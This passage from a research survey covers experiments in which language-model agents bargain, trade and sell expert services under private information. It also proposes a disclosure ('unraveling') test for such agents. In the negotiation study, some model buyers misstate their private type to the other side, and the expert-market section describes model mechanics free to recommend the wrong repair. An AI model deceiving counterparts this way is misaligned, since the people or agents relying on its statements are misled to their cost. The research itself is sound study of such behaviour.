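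In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supplies, language-model buyers had a private type, high or low, which they could reveal, hide or lie about. Low-type buyers told the truth about their type, directly or by implication, in 52 percent of their messages on average, and high-type buyers in 48 percent. Low types posed as high in 1.4 percent, and high types posed as low in 4 percent. Most of the other messages presumably avoided the subject, so withholding was much more common than lying, even though nobody could have checked a lie.

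Unverified messages can still make agents' behavior steadier. Lorè and colleagues had four small open models play ten rounds of four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in 19,200 pairs. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before each round. Agents changed their action between rounds 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent of the time with them. Agents that exchanged messages also cooperated more often and earned more.

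Most of this effect came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which changed their action in more than nine rounds out of ten without messages and much less often with them. In the other two models, switching fell by only 8 and 15 percentage points. The measure also doesn't distinguish steady cooperation from steady defection, or record whether agents did what they said they would.

### Facts that the experimenters supplied

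Erdogan and colleagues put true facts about the other side into each agent's instructions, so agents didn't have to decide whether to believe a disclosure. They tested ten models in three settings, usually with copies of one model on both sides. In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller alternated offers for a single item. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Agents received either partial facts, such as the order in which the other side ranked the goods, or exact values.

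Exact values helped some models and hurt others:

| Setting and model | Share of possible gains with partial facts | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the auction, true information can prevent a sale. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If the seller knows the buyer's value, he may ask for 70, and if the buyer knows the seller's cost, she may bid 50. A sale requires a bid at least as high as the ask, so the sale fails and they lose a gain of 40 they both knew about. In the trading game, several models used exact values to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total gain.

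Erdogan and colleagues scored bargaining outcomes on a scale where an equal split earns 1, a 90–10 split earns 0.36 and no agreement earns 0. With up to six messages, knowing exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 and lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Unlike the traders who proved their values in the earlier example, these agents had not agreed beforehand how to divide the gains.

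*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.1 in which experts, like mechanics, sold services whose quality customers couldn't judge. In one version, a rule prevented experts from charging for work they had not done, but they could still recommend the wrong repair.

A customer can learn something about a mechanic's honesty from his prices. Suppose a small repair costs him $20 and a large one $60. If he charges $50 and $90, he makes $30 on either and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If he charges $30 and $90, he makes $10 on the small repair and $30 on the large one, so customers should distrust him when he recommends the large one. The GPT-5.1 customers pushed for low prices in general instead of comparing the mechanic's profit on each repair. The rule against overcharging did not fundamentally change the market.

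### The experiment that is missing

A test of unraveling needs senders who can withhold a fact but not misstate it, and receivers who must act even when a sender discloses nothing. No published experiment with language models seems to have both. In the prediction markets and the supply negotiations, agents could withhold information, but nobody could check what they revealed. In the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, the facts that mattered were reliable, but agents did not choose whether to disclose them. Bottazzi and Park's sellers chose how much to reveal, but no buyer had to judge what they had left out.

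Experimenters could run the secret-number game that Jin and colleagues ran with people on language models, with little change. Software could pass on the number whenever the sending model chose to show it, so the model couldn't misstate it. Experimenters could also vary how often the sender has a number to show. The original game is probably in the models' training data, so experimenters could describe it in unfamiliar terms.

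Existing results suggest conflicting predictions. As advisers, language models revealed more than any equilibrium allows, so they might disclose bad numbers that they could hide. But as receivers, they might not be skeptical enough. In Galanis's markets, the typical price was right when traders had to reason about what one other trader knew. In the hardest version, which required more than two levels of such reasoning, it was no more accurate than chance. Newer models released by the spring of 2026 did better in the easier versions, but in the hardest version they mostly produced prices near one half where earlier models had been confidently wrong.

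If models stopped after two steps in the five-grade example, types 1 and 2 would both stay silent. But a receiver doesn't have to work through the steps. A buyer's program could treat a missing grade as the lowest one, and the buyer could publish the code. Type 2 would then see in advance that silence brings her only 1, without guessing what buyers think about type 3.

That rule is a mistake if some sellers have no proof to show, because the program would put their products in the lowest grade too.
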